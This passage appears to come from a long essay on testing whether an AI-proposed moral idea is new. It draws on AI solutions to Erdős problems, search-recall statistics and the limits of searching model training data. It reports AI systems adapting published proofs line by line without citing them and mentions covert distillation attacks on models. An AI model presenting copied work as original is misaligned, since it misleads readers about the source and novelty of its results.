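The searchers would receive one version of each argument and look for any others the organisers had planted. They wouldn't know how many there were, and for some arguments there would be none. Finding a real forerunner would be a bonus, but the organisers would measure recall only on the planted texts, because those are the only ones they would have a complete list of.

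Separate results for plain rewordings, changed examples, buried paragraphs and each language would be far more useful than one average, but they would require a large test. If searchers found half of 100 planted arguments in one category, the margin of error would be about 10 percentage points either way, and reducing it to 5 would take about 400 arguments. Adding more versions of the same argument would help much less than adding different arguments, since a search that misses one version is likely to miss the others.

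Recall in such a test would probably be higher than in real searches. The ethicists would all be working from the same outline and using the vocabulary of present-day ethics, whereas Engisch and Karelitz were each answering a different question in the vocabulary of their own field.

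## How often AI results announced as new were found in older papers

Nobody has run such a test on moral arguments, but mathematicians have kept a public record of real searches. Since late 2025, people have been using AI to answer questions left by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős, who died in 1996. Others check whether the answers were already in print, and quite often they were.

### What "open" means on the list

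Erdős posed thousands of questions in papers and letters, and often offered money for the answers. Thomas Bloom, an English mathematician, began collecting them on a website in early 2023 because he found it hard to track which ones people had solved, according to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI*. By August 2026, the site listed 565 problems as solved and 652 as open.

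Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026) explain in *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* that calling a problem "open" roughly means at least one professional mathematician looked online for a published solution and didn't find one. The label therefore doesn't establish that the problem is unsolved, and later events show how reliable the search was.

In October 2025, the mathematician Mehtaab Sawhney typed one of the open problems into ChatGPT and got the reply that there was a reference. According to Scientific American, he and Mark Sellke, a mathematician on leave at OpenAI, then used ChatGPT to look for more and found forgotten solutions to nine other problems and partial solutions to 11. heise's *Creative solution* reports that OpenAI employees presented several of the problems on X as ones that GPT-5 had solved. Bloom and Terence Tao, a mathematician at the University of California,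 Los Angeles, had to explain that the model had found no new proofs.

The announcement was wrong to call the results new, but the searches were impressive. A chatbot had found ten solutions that earlier searchers had missed, so it makes sense to ask one for forerunners of a moral idea. Someone still has to check the sources it cites. In a later answer to problem 652, Google DeepMind's system relied on a theorem from a 1992 paper that Feng and colleagues couldn't find. A 1998 paper contained a similar theorem with different numbers.

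### Aletheia's 700 problems

That system, Aletheia, is a research agent built on Google's Gemini model. Between 2 and 9 December 2025, Feng and colleagues ran it on all 700 problems that Bloom's site then listed as open. Aletheia checked its own answers, and mathematicians graded the ones that passed.

| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Open problems attempted | 700 |
| Answers that passed Aletheia's own check | 212 |
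| Answers that mathematicians could mark right or wrong | 200 |
| Technically correct | 63 |
| Correct and about the question Erdős meant | 13 |
| Solutions the team believed new, at the highest count | 9 |
| Solutions counted as new when the paper first appeared | 5 |
| Solutions counted as new from 5 February 2026 | 4 |

The count fell from nine to four because people found earlier work, not because of errors in the mathematics. It dropped as the team searched the literature, again when they showed the solutions privately to outside experts, and again after they published. Each new group of readers knew of work that the previous ones had missed.

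Problem 935 accounts for the last change. It asks how much of a product of consecutive whole numbers can come from repeated prime factors, and Aletheia answered one of its three parts. After the paper appeared, Wouter van Doorn, a regular on Bloom's site, pointed out that this part was almost identical to a question in problem 367. He had posted the same construction on that problem's page on 20 November 2025, about two weeks before Aletheia's run.

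Aletheia almost certainly didn't copy him. According to its logs, it never opened the page, and the comment was too recent to be in the underlying model's training data. Problem 935 is therefore a rare case where an earlier answer exists and there is good evidence that the model didn't use it. Feng and colleagues add that the argument is well known to experts and about as hard as a graduate exercise, so the model could have learned the method elsewhere.

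Outdated counts of new results can keep appearing after they have been corrected. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (Liu, 2026) gives four in November, but *From Solvers to Research* (Jiang, Liang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of work up to October, still gives five.

### Where the earlier solutions were

The last step of the project was to investigate the literature and the meaning of each question. Feng and colleagues found this the longest and most difficult part, and the places where earlier solutions turned up help explain why.

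| Problem | Where the earlier solution was | Why a searcher could miss it |
|---|---|---|
| 333 | A 1977 paper by Erdős and Donald Newman | It was published before Erdős asked the question |
| 397 | A 2012 test for choosing China's mathematics olympiad team | It was a contest question |
| 659 | A 2014 blog post by Adam Sheffer | It leaves out one case that a full solution needs |
| 935 | A comment on Bloom's site | It was on another problem's page |
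| 1089 | A remark in a 1981 paper by Bannai and Bannai | They seem not to have known that Erdős had asked |

A search for papers about Erdős's question would probably have missed most of these. Problem 707 is an even more extreme case, because Marshall Hall gave an offhand example in 1947 that disproved the conjecture decades before Erdős made it.

People who knew the field well also missed earlier papers. On Christmas morning 2025, Kevin Barreto, a Cambridge undergraduate, posted a proof of problem 333 that he believed was the first by an AI working alone. Within hours, another user pointed to the 1977 paper. Barreto wrote that he had now made this mistake twice, and asked everyone on the site to search the literature more thoroughly.

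The step was also slow because the team had to work out what each question meant. Someone who misreads a question will search for the wrong earlier result. Fifty of the 63 technically correct answers solved a version that Erdős hadn't intended, often a trivial one. Aletheia lacked the definitions used on Bloom's site and often interpreted a technical term in another valid sense. In problem 75, Erdős's own printed wording was at fault.

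### Problem 397 and a Chinese contest

Problem 397 is simple enough to check by hand. It concerns the number of ways to choose half of an even number of things. For example, there are 20 ways to choose 3 things from 6. Erdős asked whether there are only finitely many pairs of different sets of these numbers that have the same product.

Aletheia found a recipe that gives infinitely many. For any whole number k from 3 upwards, it pairs the sets

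{k, 2k − 2, 8k² − 8k + 2} and {k − 1, 2k, 8k² − 8k + 1}.

With k = 3, these are {3, 4, 50} and {2, 6, 49}. For the first set, there are 20 ways to choose 3 things from 6 and 70 ways to choose 4 from 8. For the second set, there are 6 ways to choose 2 from 4 and 924 ways to choose 6 from 12. The number of ways to choose 50 from 100 is 3.96 times the number of ways to choose 49 from 98. The two products match because 20 × 70 × 3.96 and 6 × 924 both equal 5,544.

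GPT-5.2 Pro, working with a proof-checking system called Aristotle, later produced the same recipe. Somebody then noticed that the problem was essentially Problem 3 from the first day of the 2012 Chinese test, a question that one person had called too easy on a web page about the test.

The matching recipes don't show whether both AI systems had memorised the contest solution. They may have, since people discuss olympiad questions all over the web. But teenagers were supposed to find this recipe under exam conditions, so two strong models could also have worked it out separately.

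### "Subconscious plagiarism"

Feng and colleagues use the phrase "subconscious plagiarism" for cases in which an AI reproduces something it learned in training without acknowledging the source. They read Aletheia's logs to make sure it hadn't looked up the earlier solutions to problems such as 397 and 1089 while working. The logs can't show what the model had learned in training.

They think problem 1089 is a very likely case. The problem is to find how many points in a space of many dimensions are needed to guarantee a given number of different distances between them. Aletheia never opened the 1981 paper that contains the answer, but it repeatedly mentioned that paper's 1983 sequel, which has almost the same title and authors, in its reasoning. This suggests that it had quite possibly trained on the original too.

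First Proof, a project in which mathematicians test AI systems on research problems whose solutions they haven't published, provides clearer evidence. According to *Beyond Correctness* (2026), systems in the second round did better on problems that resembled a published result. In several cases they adapted an existing proof line by line, keeping its terminology and notation, and didn't cite it. The shared notation suggests copying, as the fictitious listings did in the telephone directory case, because someone who reached the proof independently would be unlikely to choose all the same symbols.

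Apart from such cases, calling a result "plagiarism" assumes that the answer came from the source, which investigators usually can't show. Feng and colleagues classify 1089 as "independent rediscovery", even though they suspect otherwise. Checking a proof by computer doesn't show where it came from, since a copied proof is as valid as an original one.

### Problem 728, where the search found nothing

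Barreto and his friend Liam Price had more success with problem 728. By 4 January 2026, they had a solution from GPT-5.2 Pro, which Aristotle turned into a proof that a computer could check. *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (Sothanaphan, 2026) describes problem 728 as the first Erdős problem that people regard as fully solved by an AI system on its own.

The problem is to find how large a + b − n can be when a! × b! divides n! × (a + b − n)! exactly, where n! is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to n. The proof shows that, for infinitely many n, a + b − n can be about any chosen multiple of the logarithm of n, even when a and b are both well below n.

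The main tool is Ernst Kummer's theorem about the numbers that appear in problem 397, which count the ways to choose m things from 2m. The number of times a prime p divides such a number equals the number of carries when m is added to itself in base p. For example, 3 is 11 in binary, and adding 11 to 11 takes two carries. There are 20 ways to choose 3 things from 6, and 2 divides 20 exactly twice. The proof shows that some values of m produce enough carries for every relevant prime at once.

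A forum user called KoishiChan, who had also posted the 1977 solution to problem 333, searched the literature for an earlier proof. Tao found further related papers, but nobody found the result itself. Tao wrote that, to the best of their knowledge, it was not in the literature. He added that people had later found older solutions to most previous problems of this kind.

The search did find closely related work. Carl Pomerance had used Kummer's theorem in much the same way to show that, for any fixed k and almost every n, the number of ways to choose n things from 2n is divisible by n + k. Sothanaphan lists two differences in the new proof, where k grows with n and the divisor is a more complicated expression than n + k. After seeing the AI's result, Pomerance extended his method to get similar results, and Barreto stresses that the AI's argument closely follows earlier human work. A patent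 examiner might therefore accept the result as novel and still ask whether it was obvious.

Mathematicians can state exactly how the new theorem differs from Pomerance's, and anyone who doubts that the difference matters can check whether the old theorem implies the new one. People would have to argue about how standing-to-be-wrong differs from dignity of risk and whether that difference matters.

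People announced an AI solution to Problem 281 as new, but others later found an earlier solution in the literature that used a different argument. Feng and colleagues list the AI solution among the results that proved redundant, but also include it in their table of novel AI results. Whether it belongs in that table depends on whether "new" describes the answer or the argument. The same question arises when a model gives an original reason for an old moral conclusion.

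### The register's counts

Tao started a public register of AI work on the Erdős problems. The page says that it is no longer updated and that its latest data are from 30 June 2026, so the counts that Jiang and colleagues took from it in September are probably the final ones. They separate problems that AI solved without significant human help according to what people knew about earlier work:

- For 57 problems, nobody had found comparable literature.
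- For 24 problems, somebody found comparable literature afterwards.
- For 37 problems, people already knew of the literature that the AI built on.

Only solutions in the first two groups could at first have passed for new. Somebody later found comparable work for 24 of the 81 problems in those groups, or about 30 per cent.

Jiang and colleagues removed repeated problems within each category, but the same problem can still appear in two categories, for instance if different AI systems solved it in different ways. If all 24 were also among the 57, the share would be 24 out of 57, or 42 per cent. The share of problems is therefore between 30 and 42 per cent, assuming the register is accurate.

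That assumption is generous, because the register includes partial, incorrect and unverified solutions, and "comparable" literature doesn't have to contain the identical result. But people may still find earlier versions of some of the 57, which would raise the share. Feng and colleagues call their own classification an upper bound on novelty for the same reason.

Aletheia's results suggest that a more thorough search finds more earlier work. Aletheia solved eight problems, at least in part, with its own arguments, not counting five for which it found a published solution. Four of the eight solutions had forerunners. Eight problems are too few for a reliable percentage, but this team searched unusually thoroughly.

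Open questions outside Erdős's list can have overlooked answers too. Acuaviva and Acuaviva (2026), in *Mathematical Discovery in the Wild*, describe a system that collects open questions from papers on Banach space theory, a branch of analysis, and tries to answer them. They point out that the answer to such a question may already be implicit in known results. These are often minor questions that authors left unresolved in a paper, and a later author who answers one may never mention its source.

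### Why the easy problems have forerunners

Feng and colleagues say that mathematicians today very rarely publish a result and then learn that it was already known. They think rediscovery is so common among AI solutions to Erdős problems because those solutions are too simple to attract notice when a person finds them. A mathematician who saw the answer to problem 1089 might mention it only in a remark. They find it plausible that people had already found every AI solution that has no known precedent, but never published those solutions because they seemed unimportant.

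The explanation is convincing for this group of problems, because AI mostly solved the easy ones. The Decoder reported in January 2026 that only 1 to 2 per cent of the AI attempts in a database had succeeded, mostly on easier problems. Models have improved a great deal since then, but they still solve few hard problems. *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) tested five models on 68 open problems that mathematicians had chosen for their interest and difficulty. An early version of GPT-6 Astra solved two, and the others solved none.

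Famous problems are also much less likely to have a forgotten solution. In May 2026, an OpenAI model disproved Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how many pairs among a set of points can be the same distance apart. According to Quanta Magazine, the model used ideas from a distant branch of mathematics that nobody had successfully applied to the problem before. Specialists had been thinking about the conjecture for 80 years and would surely have noticed an earlier disproof.

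Even for important results, searching published work isn't always enough. Liu notes that when OpenAI announced ten advances in August 2026, researchers in the field raised the possibility that key ideas came from their own unpublished work. The amount to check is also growing quickly. In October, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts at once, about half of them unverified at the time. If finding earlier work was the slowest step for 13 solutions, nobody is likely to do it thoroughly for hundreds.

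### What carries over to ethics

Mathematicians had big advantages over anyone tracing a moral idea. Each problem had a number and a written statement, a proposed answer was right or wrong, and experts were competing to find earlier solutions. They still missed earlier work that was in print or on public web pages, so one ethicist's failed search should count as much weaker evidence of novelty than the failure to find an earlier solution to problem 728.

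The 30 per cent figure isn't reliable even as a rough starting probability for a moral idea, because it comes from easy, neglected problems that suddenly had a large audience. Moral ideas might have earlier versions more often, since people have discussed moral questions for longer and without special training. But fewer of those versions might be found, because hardly anyone is looking for them.

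The point about simplicity applies to part of Claude's proposal. Noticing that doctors accept a child's consent but overrule her refusal takes no expertise, so a nurse or a parent could already have said so in a letter or an online comment. Fewer people have probably proposed judging standing and risk separately, with an entitlement that grows in stages, which makes that part more likely to be new.

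But a simple idea is easier to publish in ethics than in mathematics. Singer's drowning child argument is short and easy to follow, and it became one of the best known in ethics. An ethicist who thought of a simple, powerful objection to children's assent would have good reason to publish it. So the earlier statements that a search is most likely to miss are remarks by people who weren't writing as ethicists, or who were writing about something else.

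Such remarks are harder to find in ethics because the field has no equivalent of Bloom's list. Once Bloom had collected the problems, someone who remembered a 1981 paper or a Chinese exam could connect it to a particular problem and report the connection. A nurse who complained about assent in 1985 had no list where she could see that her complaint answered someone's question, and a reader who remembers it has no obvious place to report it.

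An investigator could partly make up for this by showing the idea to more people. The number of Aletheia's solutions counted as new kept falling as more people read them, even after a team of mathematicians had finished searching. For standing-to-be-wrong, the investigator could send a two-sentence version to paediatric nurses, disability advocates and historians of childhood, and ask whether they had heard the idea before.

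## What an empty search result can prove

Suppose none of the nurses, advocates and historians has come across the idea of standing-to-be-wrong, and a search of the corpus finds no forerunner either. This is evidence that the idea is new, though not proof, and its strength depends on how good the search was.

### How an empty result changes the probability

Let p be the probability, before anyone searches, that no forerunner exists. Let r be the chance that the search finds a forerunner if there is one. After an empty result, the probability that no forerunner exists is

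p ÷ (p + (1 − p)(1 − r))

If 20 of 100 ideas have no forerunner, p is 0.2. A search with an r of 0.7 finds nothing for those 20, or for 24 of the 80 ideas that do have a forerunner. So 20 of the 44 empty results, or 45 per cent, are for ideas with no forerunner. An investigator who began with a 20 per cent probability that an idea was new should therefore still think, after an empty result, that it is slightly more likely than not to be old. The table shows the probability that an idea is new after an empty result for other values of p and r.

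| Probability before the search (p) | r = 0.7 | r = 0.95 | r = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 6% | 29% | 67% |
| 20% | 45% | 83% | 96% |
| 50% | 77% | 95% | 99% |

If an idea has only one forerunner, r equals recall. If it has several, r is higher, because the search needs to find only one of them. For example, if an idea has ten forerunners and the search has an independent 20 per cent chance of finding each, it will find at least one 89 per cent of the time (1 − 0.8¹⁰). An empty result is therefore stronger evidence that an idea is uncommon than that nobody has ever stated it.

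An investigator will find a forerunner only if the collection contains it, the search returns it and a reader recognises it. If each of these has an independent 90 per cent chance of happening, then r, the chance that all three happen, is about 73 per cent.

### Why reading at random fails

One way to look for missed forerunners is to read documents picked at random. If none of n random documents contains the idea, we can be 95 per cent confident that no more than about 3 in every n documents do (the "rule of three"). For example, if 3 in every 10,000 documents contained the idea, a random sample of 10,000 would miss all of them about 5 per cent of the time (0.9997¹⁰⁰⁰⁰).

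Reading 10,000 documents at five minutes each would take about five months of full-time work. If none of them stated the idea, the reader still couldn't rule out that as many as 3 in 10,000 documents in OLMo 2's training data do. Liu and colleagues count 3.16 billion documents in that data, so about 950,000 could state the idea.

A computer can search a much larger sample, but even 1 per cent of the corpus has only a 1 per cent chance of including a statement that occurs once, such as a nurse's one letter about assent. If the statement occurs m times in unrelated places, the chance of including at least one copy is 1 − 0.99ᵐ, which reaches 95 per cent at about 300 copies. Spiesberger and colleagues could find duplicates of beginners' programming tasks in a 1 per cent sample because the corpus contains so many.

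Choosing the documents more cleverly doesn't remove the problem. *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation* (Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari, 2026) examines how to guarantee that a search has missed fewer than m relevant documents among the N it left out. It proves that a reasonably reliable check must read, on average, at least N ÷ 4m of those documents when none are relevant, even if the reader chooses each one based on those already read. Ruling out a single missed document among 3.16 billion would therefore require reading about 790 million.

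The proof assumes nothing about where the missing documents might be. A search that ranks likely forerunners near the top can therefore do far better, but only if the ranking is good, which requires separate evidence.

Reading the search results more carefully doesn't show whether the search missed relevant documents. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari compare two cases in which a search returns exactly the same documents. In the first, all the documents the search left out are irrelevant, and in the second, they are all relevant. Someone who reads only the results can't tell the two cases apart.

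Lawyers who have to hand over relevant documents to an opponent sample the documents their search left out, a method called elusion sampling. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari give an invented example in which a program flags 30,000 of 100,000 sentences. Reviewers check 300 of the other 70,000 and find nothing relevant, so they estimate that the program missed at most 853 relevant sentences. From a sample of the flagged sentences, they estimate that at least 4,983 of the 30,000 are relevant. With 95 per cent confidence overall, recall (the share of relevant sentences that the program flagged) is therefore at least 4,983 ÷ (4,983 + 853), or 85 per cent.

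For a search that found no forerunners, the same calculation gives 0 ÷ (0 + 853), so the guaranteed recall is zero no matter how many irrelevant documents the reviewers have checked.

### Testing the search on known restatements

Investigators can instead estimate r by running the search on restatements known to be in the collection. If it finds all 60 out of 60, they can be 95 per cent confident that it misses no more than about 5 per cent of texts like those. With an r of at least 0.95, an empty result would raise a 20 per cent probability that the collection contains no earlier statement to at least 83 per cent. To lower the limit on misses to 1 per cent, the search would have to find all of 299 restatements. One miss in 60 raises the limit to about 8 per cent, and three misses raise it to about 12 per cent.

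The investigators can plant the restatements themselves, as in the blind test described earlier, or use real ones. In 1990, the US Census Bureau sponsored a test with planted people when it tried to count homeless people on the streets at night. According to *Issues in the use of a plant capture method*, unobtrusive observers waited at a sample of street sites during the count. The share of observers whom the census takers counted estimates the share of homeless people they counted at such sites. But this estimate doesn't cover people who slept elsewhere, just as texts planted in a corpus can't show how many forerunners are in books outside it.

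Investigators have to finish designing a search before they test it. *Existing evidence on the impact of changes in marine ecosystem structure* used the same articles for both steps. The reviewers listed 30 articles that they considered important, then revised their search terms to retrieve them. The final search found 29 of the 30, which the reviewers reported as 96.7 per cent "comprehensiveness". Revising the terms this way is sensible, but the percentage is a poor estimate of recall because the reviewers had fitted the search to those 30 articles. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari would require a fresh set of articles for the final test.

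The test texts should also be as hard to find as a real forerunner. Scholars have already traced the history of famous ideas, which makes those ideas convenient to test with but too easy to find. Someone looking for early versions of the trolley problem can search for its name and find articles that discuss Engisch and Welzel. Embedding programs were probably trained on those articles too. Standing-to-be-wrong has no such literature, so a search that finds every early trolley case might still miss the only forerunner of standing-to-be-wrong.

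Better test texts would be forerunners that somebody found by accident, such as a remark in an article on another subject. The investigators would also have to remove from the collection any later text that points to these forerunners. Having a language model write restatements would be easier, but Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari point out that a test on paraphrases covers only the method that produced them. A model that rewords a text sentence by sentence would never produce anything like Karelitz's arrow.

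The closest figures for how much real searches find come from systematic reviews, in which medical researchers try to find every study of a question. *Improving search efficiency for systematic reviews of diagnostic test accuracy* examined nine of them. Their searches of two large medical databases found 256 of the 302 articles that the reviews eventually included, or 85 per cent, with individual reviews ranging from 60 to 100 per cent. The searches probably found a smaller share of all the relevant articles, because the 302 don't include any that the reviewers missed entirely.

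With an r of 0.85, an empty result would raise the probability that an idea is new from 20 per cent to about 63 per cent. Searches for moral ideas probably have a lower r, because these reviewers had databases with subject headings and were looking for a type of study that usually names the test it evaluates.

### What two search teams can learn from each other

If an idea has several forerunners, two teams that search separately can estimate how many they both missed. Biologists call the method capture-recapture, and the Danish scientist Petersen used it in 1896 to estimate how many fish were migrating into a fjord.

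Suppose one team finds 12 forerunners and the other finds 10, and six are on both lists. The second team found half of the first team's 12. If it found the same share of all forerunners, its 10 are half the total, so there are about 20 (12 × 10 ÷ 6). Together the teams found 16 different texts, which leaves about four that neither found.

The estimate is rough because the numbers are so small. *Estimating Omissions from Searches* (Webster and Kemp, 2012) shows that some widely used versions of the formula often give totals that are too low. Webster and Kemp's own version, as presented in *Inferring the size of the causal universe* (2018), gives about 22 here. The choice of statistical model can matter much more. In a medical review described in *Regularization approaches in clinical biostatistics*, one model estimated 82 missing articles and another estimated 127.

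The method works best when the two searches fail for different reasons. Spoor, Airey and colleagues (1996), in *Use of the capture-recapture technique*, searched one diabetes journal for clinical trials, both through the Medline database and by hand. They estimated that there were 160 trials and that the two searches together had missed only two. The hand search missed some trials through human error, while Medline missed others because of poor indexing. As Spoor and colleagues warn, the estimated total will be too low if the articles that one search finds are also easier for the other to find. Two teams that use the same embedding program will probably have this problem, since both will miss whatever the program ranks too low.

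If neither team finds anything, the formula becomes 0 × 0 ÷ 0, which is undefined. Capture-recapture therefore can't show whether no forerunner exists or both teams are bad at finding forerunners.

The teams can still use the method to test themselves on ideas that have many forerunners. In the example above, the first team found six of the second team's 10, so its recall is about 60 per cent, and the second team's is about 50 per cent. If their misses are unrelated, together they find about 80 per cent. They could use 0.8 as a rough value of r for an idea with a single forerunner, provided that forerunner is no harder to find than the ones they practised on.

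### When to stop searching

Every further day of searching raises r a little, so the investigator has to decide when to stop. Most research on this question comes from legal disclosure and systematic reviews. Lawyers may have to show that they have found a set share of the relevant documents, so the usual stopping rules aim at a recall target. *Statistical stopping criteria for automated screening in systematic reviews* (Callaghan and Müller-Hansen, 2020) proposes a statistical test for when reviewers have probably reached such a target. *The capture–mark–recapture technique can be used as a stopping rule* instead uses the overlap between databases to estimate how many articles remain.

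A recall target, which sets the share of relevant documents a search should find, makes little sense for checking whether a moral idea is new. One forerunner settles the question, and until the investigator finds one, there may be none to find. Fletcher and Stevenson (2026) treat patent searches this way in *Decision-Theoretic Stopping Rules for Document Screening*. Their searcher reads down a ranked list and stops at the first piece of prior art, or when reading further is no longer worthwhile.

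Under the rule, the searcher recalculates r after each document. Past searches with known answers show how likely a document with a given score is to be prior art, if any exists. Suppose the chances for the first three documents are 30, 20 and 10 per cent. If prior art exists, the chance that none of the three is prior art is 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.9, so r is about 0.5. Fletcher and Stevenson start from a 50 per cent probability that no prior art exists, which three misses would raise to about 66 per cent. The searcher continues only if the chance that the next document is prior art, multiplied by the value of knowing the truth, outweighs the effort of reading it.

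The researchers tested several rules on 1,000 patents, half of which had prior art in the collection. With one setting, the simplest rule required reading an average of 3.4 documents per patent and led to the right decision for 89 per cent of patents. A rule with a recall target required reading 2,148 documents and led to the right decision every time. The short search did well partly because many patents had several pieces of prior art, and finding any one was enough. It found only 8 per cent of the relevant documents, so it would miss a moral idea's only forerunner if that document were 5,000 places down the list.

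In *Confidence-Based Stopping Methods for Systematic Reviews* (Fletcher and Stevenson, 2026), reviewers stop once they have read enough to make a decision. They needed far fewer documents, and in most cases their conclusion still agreed with the full evidence.

Applying these rules to moral ideas is harder because nobody has the past searches needed to estimate the chances. An investigator can still reason in the same way. Suppose the search so far leaves a 17 per cent probability that a forerunner exists, and that, if it does, the next 100 results have a 2 per cent chance of containing it. Reading them has about one chance in 300 of changing the answer. A blogger might reasonably stop there. A hospital that is about to base its consent policy on the idea might continue, since the forerunner could lead to decades of criticism. (Literature searches do sometimes pay off handsomely: Webster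 and Kemp mention the one in 1938 that rediscovered Alexander Fleming's papers on penicillin.)

### The sceptic's objection

A sceptic can reply that these calculations give false precision, because p is a guess. Someone who thinks that 98 per cent of moral ideas have forerunners starts with a 2 per cent chance that the idea is new, and an empty result from even an excellent search, with an r of 0.95, raises that only to 29 per cent. The same result raises a starting chance of 50 per cent to 95 per cent. We can't settle which starting point is right for ethics from the share of apparently new Erdős solutions that turned out to have earlier versions.

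This is a good reason not to announce that an idea is "83 per cent likely to be new". But the strength of the evidence doesn't depend on p. An empty result multiplies the odds that no forerunner exists by 1 ÷ (1 − r), which is 20 when r is 0.95 but only about 3 when r is 0.7. An investigator can publish this multiplier and let readers apply it to their own starting odds.

The sceptic's other, more damaging complaint is that repeating a search may add little, because searches tend to miss the same things. Three searches that each find 70 per cent of earlier statements would together find 97 per cent if their misses were unrelated. If all three depend on the same embedding program, they could together find barely more than 70 per cent.

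The test is also weaker when misses are related. Sixty restatements of only ten arguments may amount to little more than ten separate trials, and ten successes out of ten suggest only that the miss rate is below about 26 per cent.

A search can also miss one kind of text more than others. In *Are greenhouse gas fluxes lower from ley or perennial fallow*, the plan for a review of farming research, the database searches found every test article the databases held except one, which was in Danish with a short, uninformative English abstract. The reviewers' Google Scholar search also missed a thesis that contained all their search words, because it wasn't among the top 300 results.

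An average can hide such gaps. Suppose a search finds 95 per cent of English forerunners but only 10 per cent of those in other languages, and that a fifth of all forerunners are in other languages. Its overall r is 0.78, but a test that used only English texts would put it at about 0.95. Investigators can reduce this problem by testing each language and type of text separately, but they still have to guess how forerunners are divided among these groups.

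The sceptic is right that nobody can calculate r exactly for an unknown forerunner. But giving a recall figure is still more useful than reporting only that nothing was found, because other people can challenge the figure. A critic who thinks the test was too easy can add harder texts and run it again. Without a recall figure, readers can't tell how thorough the search was.

### What to disclose

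Even professional reviewers often describe their searches badly, according to *PRISMA-S* (2021), a guideline for reporting literature searches in systematic reviews. Sothanaphan's account of Erdős problem 728 is a better model. He names the searcher, gives the date and says that an earlier solution may exist, since it is "impossible to disprove the possibility". He also mentions that this searcher had often found earlier solutions to problems when people credited the solution to AI. That record is a kind of recall test on the relevant kind of problem, but readers would also need to know how often the searcher had missed an earlier solution.

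Besides the wording of the idea, the collections and languages covered and the stopping date, a report of an empty result for a moral idea should disclose:

- what the investigators decided, before searching, to count as a forerunner
- the exact queries and programs, how far down each list of results they read, and who or what judged the matches
- the texts they used to test the search, where those came from, and whether they changed the search afterwards
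- how many of the test texts the search found, with separate figures for each language and type of text
- the closest texts they rejected, and what each one lacked
- the starting probability, if they give a probability that the idea is new

As an example with invented figures, a report on standing-to-be-wrong might state that a search of English and German texts, which ended on 1 December 2026, found no forerunner. The closest text was Perske's article on the dignity of risk, which doesn't separate a person's standing from the danger of the choice. When tested on little-known restatements, the same search found 57 of 60 in English and 11 of 20 in German. It could therefore miss up to 12 per cent of such texts in English and 65 per cent in German. The empty result multiplies the odds against an English forerunner by at least eight, but may multiply the odds against a German one by only about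 one and a half, so a reader would know to look next in German.

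## Whether the searched text is what the model learned from

Even a search that finds every earlier statement of an idea in a collection shows little about a model that learned from different text. This limits any search for earlier statements of Claude's proposal about children, because Anthropic keeps Claude's training corpus secret. The studies that traced answers to training data mostly used models whose developers had published that data.

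### Models whose training text anyone can search

Some models can be downloaded even though their training data isn't available to search. Spiesberger and colleagues trained Alibaba's Qwen3 in one of their experiments, but they could look for duplicates only in Olmo 3's corpus because Alibaba hasn't published Qwen3's. The table lists the best-known open-data models.

| Model | Developer | Largest version (parameters) | Text (tokens) | Public search tool |
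|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 | Allen Institute for AI | 32 billion | 6 trillion | OLMoTrace |
| OLMo 2 | Allen Institute for AI | 32 billion | 4.6 trillion | OLMoTrace, infini-gram |
| Apertus | Swiss universities | 70 billion | 15 trillion | None known |
| K2-V2 | A university in Abu Dhabi | 70 billion | 12 trillion | None known |
| SmolLM3 | Hugging Face | 3 billion | 11 trillion | None known |
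| Pythia | EleutherAI | 12 billion | 0.3 trillion | infini-gram |

(The figures for Apertus, K2-V2 and SmolLM3 are for text read during training, so they may count repeated text more than once.)

These models are much weaker than the best closed ones. In the Allen Institute's own tests, the largest Olmo 3 performed nearly as well as Qwen3-32B, a mid-sized model that Alibaba released in April 2025. Closed models have improved a lot since then, so Olmo 3 is probably well over a year behind. The smaller version that Spiesberger and colleagues tested scored 28 per cent on a set of detective puzzles, where guessing would score about 24.

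The moral ideas that people most want to trace will therefore tend to come from models whose training data they can't search. Findings about open-data models may also not apply to closed ones. Within the Pythia family, larger models reused more wording from their training data, but nobody outside the companies that build models as capable as Claude can test whether that trend continues in them.

### What a search of open data can miss

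About one token in 2,900 of OLMo 2's training data, or 1.6 billion tokens, comes from post-training, the later stages that teach a model how to answer. Liu and colleagues found the calculation of 210 ways to choose four things from ten in this small portion, so a search of the pretraining corpus alone could have missed it.

The three models that OLMoTrace first covered had the same pretraining data but slightly different post-training data, so an investigator needs to know which model gave the answer. A search of corrected data could also miss text that an earlier version of the model learned from. For example, Spiesberger and colleagues found copied logic puzzles in Olmo 3's reinforcement learning data, and its developers have since fixed the error.

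Reinforcement learning can also teach a model something that appears in no document. The model tries many answers to each prompt, and training makes the highly scored ones more likely. Developers may publish the prompts without publishing every answer the model tried. If a model first produced a moral argument in one of these answers and the answer scored highly, a search of the prompts would not find it.

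Some training text comes from other models, such as the replies in Olmo 3's post-training data that Qwen3 wrote. Qwen3 could have learned an argument for children's right to err from an essay and repeated it in one of those replies. A search of Olmo 3's data would find the reply, but the essay might not be in that data. The reply alone would not show whether a person had ever made the argument.

Developers may not disclose that they trained a model on another model's answers. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) describes covert campaigns in which other companies collect a model's answers, often through networks of fraudulent accounts, and use them to copy its abilities. Anthropic estimates that its new defences have reduced this collection by 90 to 99 per cent. This is a company's account of its competitors, based on what it calls early evidence. If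 such copying happens, a rival model that proposed standing-to-be-wrong might have learned it from Claude, and its developer would have little reason to say so.

Programs that transcribe scanned books and papers often read "rn" as "m", so an exact search for "children learn by being wrong" can miss a copy transcribed as "children leam by being wrong". If a program transcribes 95 per cent of words correctly and its errors are independent, it will get a four-word phrase right 81 per cent of the time and a ten-word phrase only 60 per cent. Short queries therefore help, and embeddings can often tolerate a few misspelled words. But no search can find a book that the developers left out, and open corpora contain few recent books because their builders usually have no right to republish them.

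A model can also take an idea from text it receives while answering, such as an uploaded file or a web page it opens. Liu and colleagues distinguish OLMoTrace, which looks for matching documents after the model has answered, from systems that fetch documents first and base the answer on them. With such systems, the source could be an essay published yesterday. A full log of the session would show any text the model had received, just as logs showed which pages Aletheia had opened, but the comment containing Claude's proposal came without one.

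### Substitutes for a closed corpus

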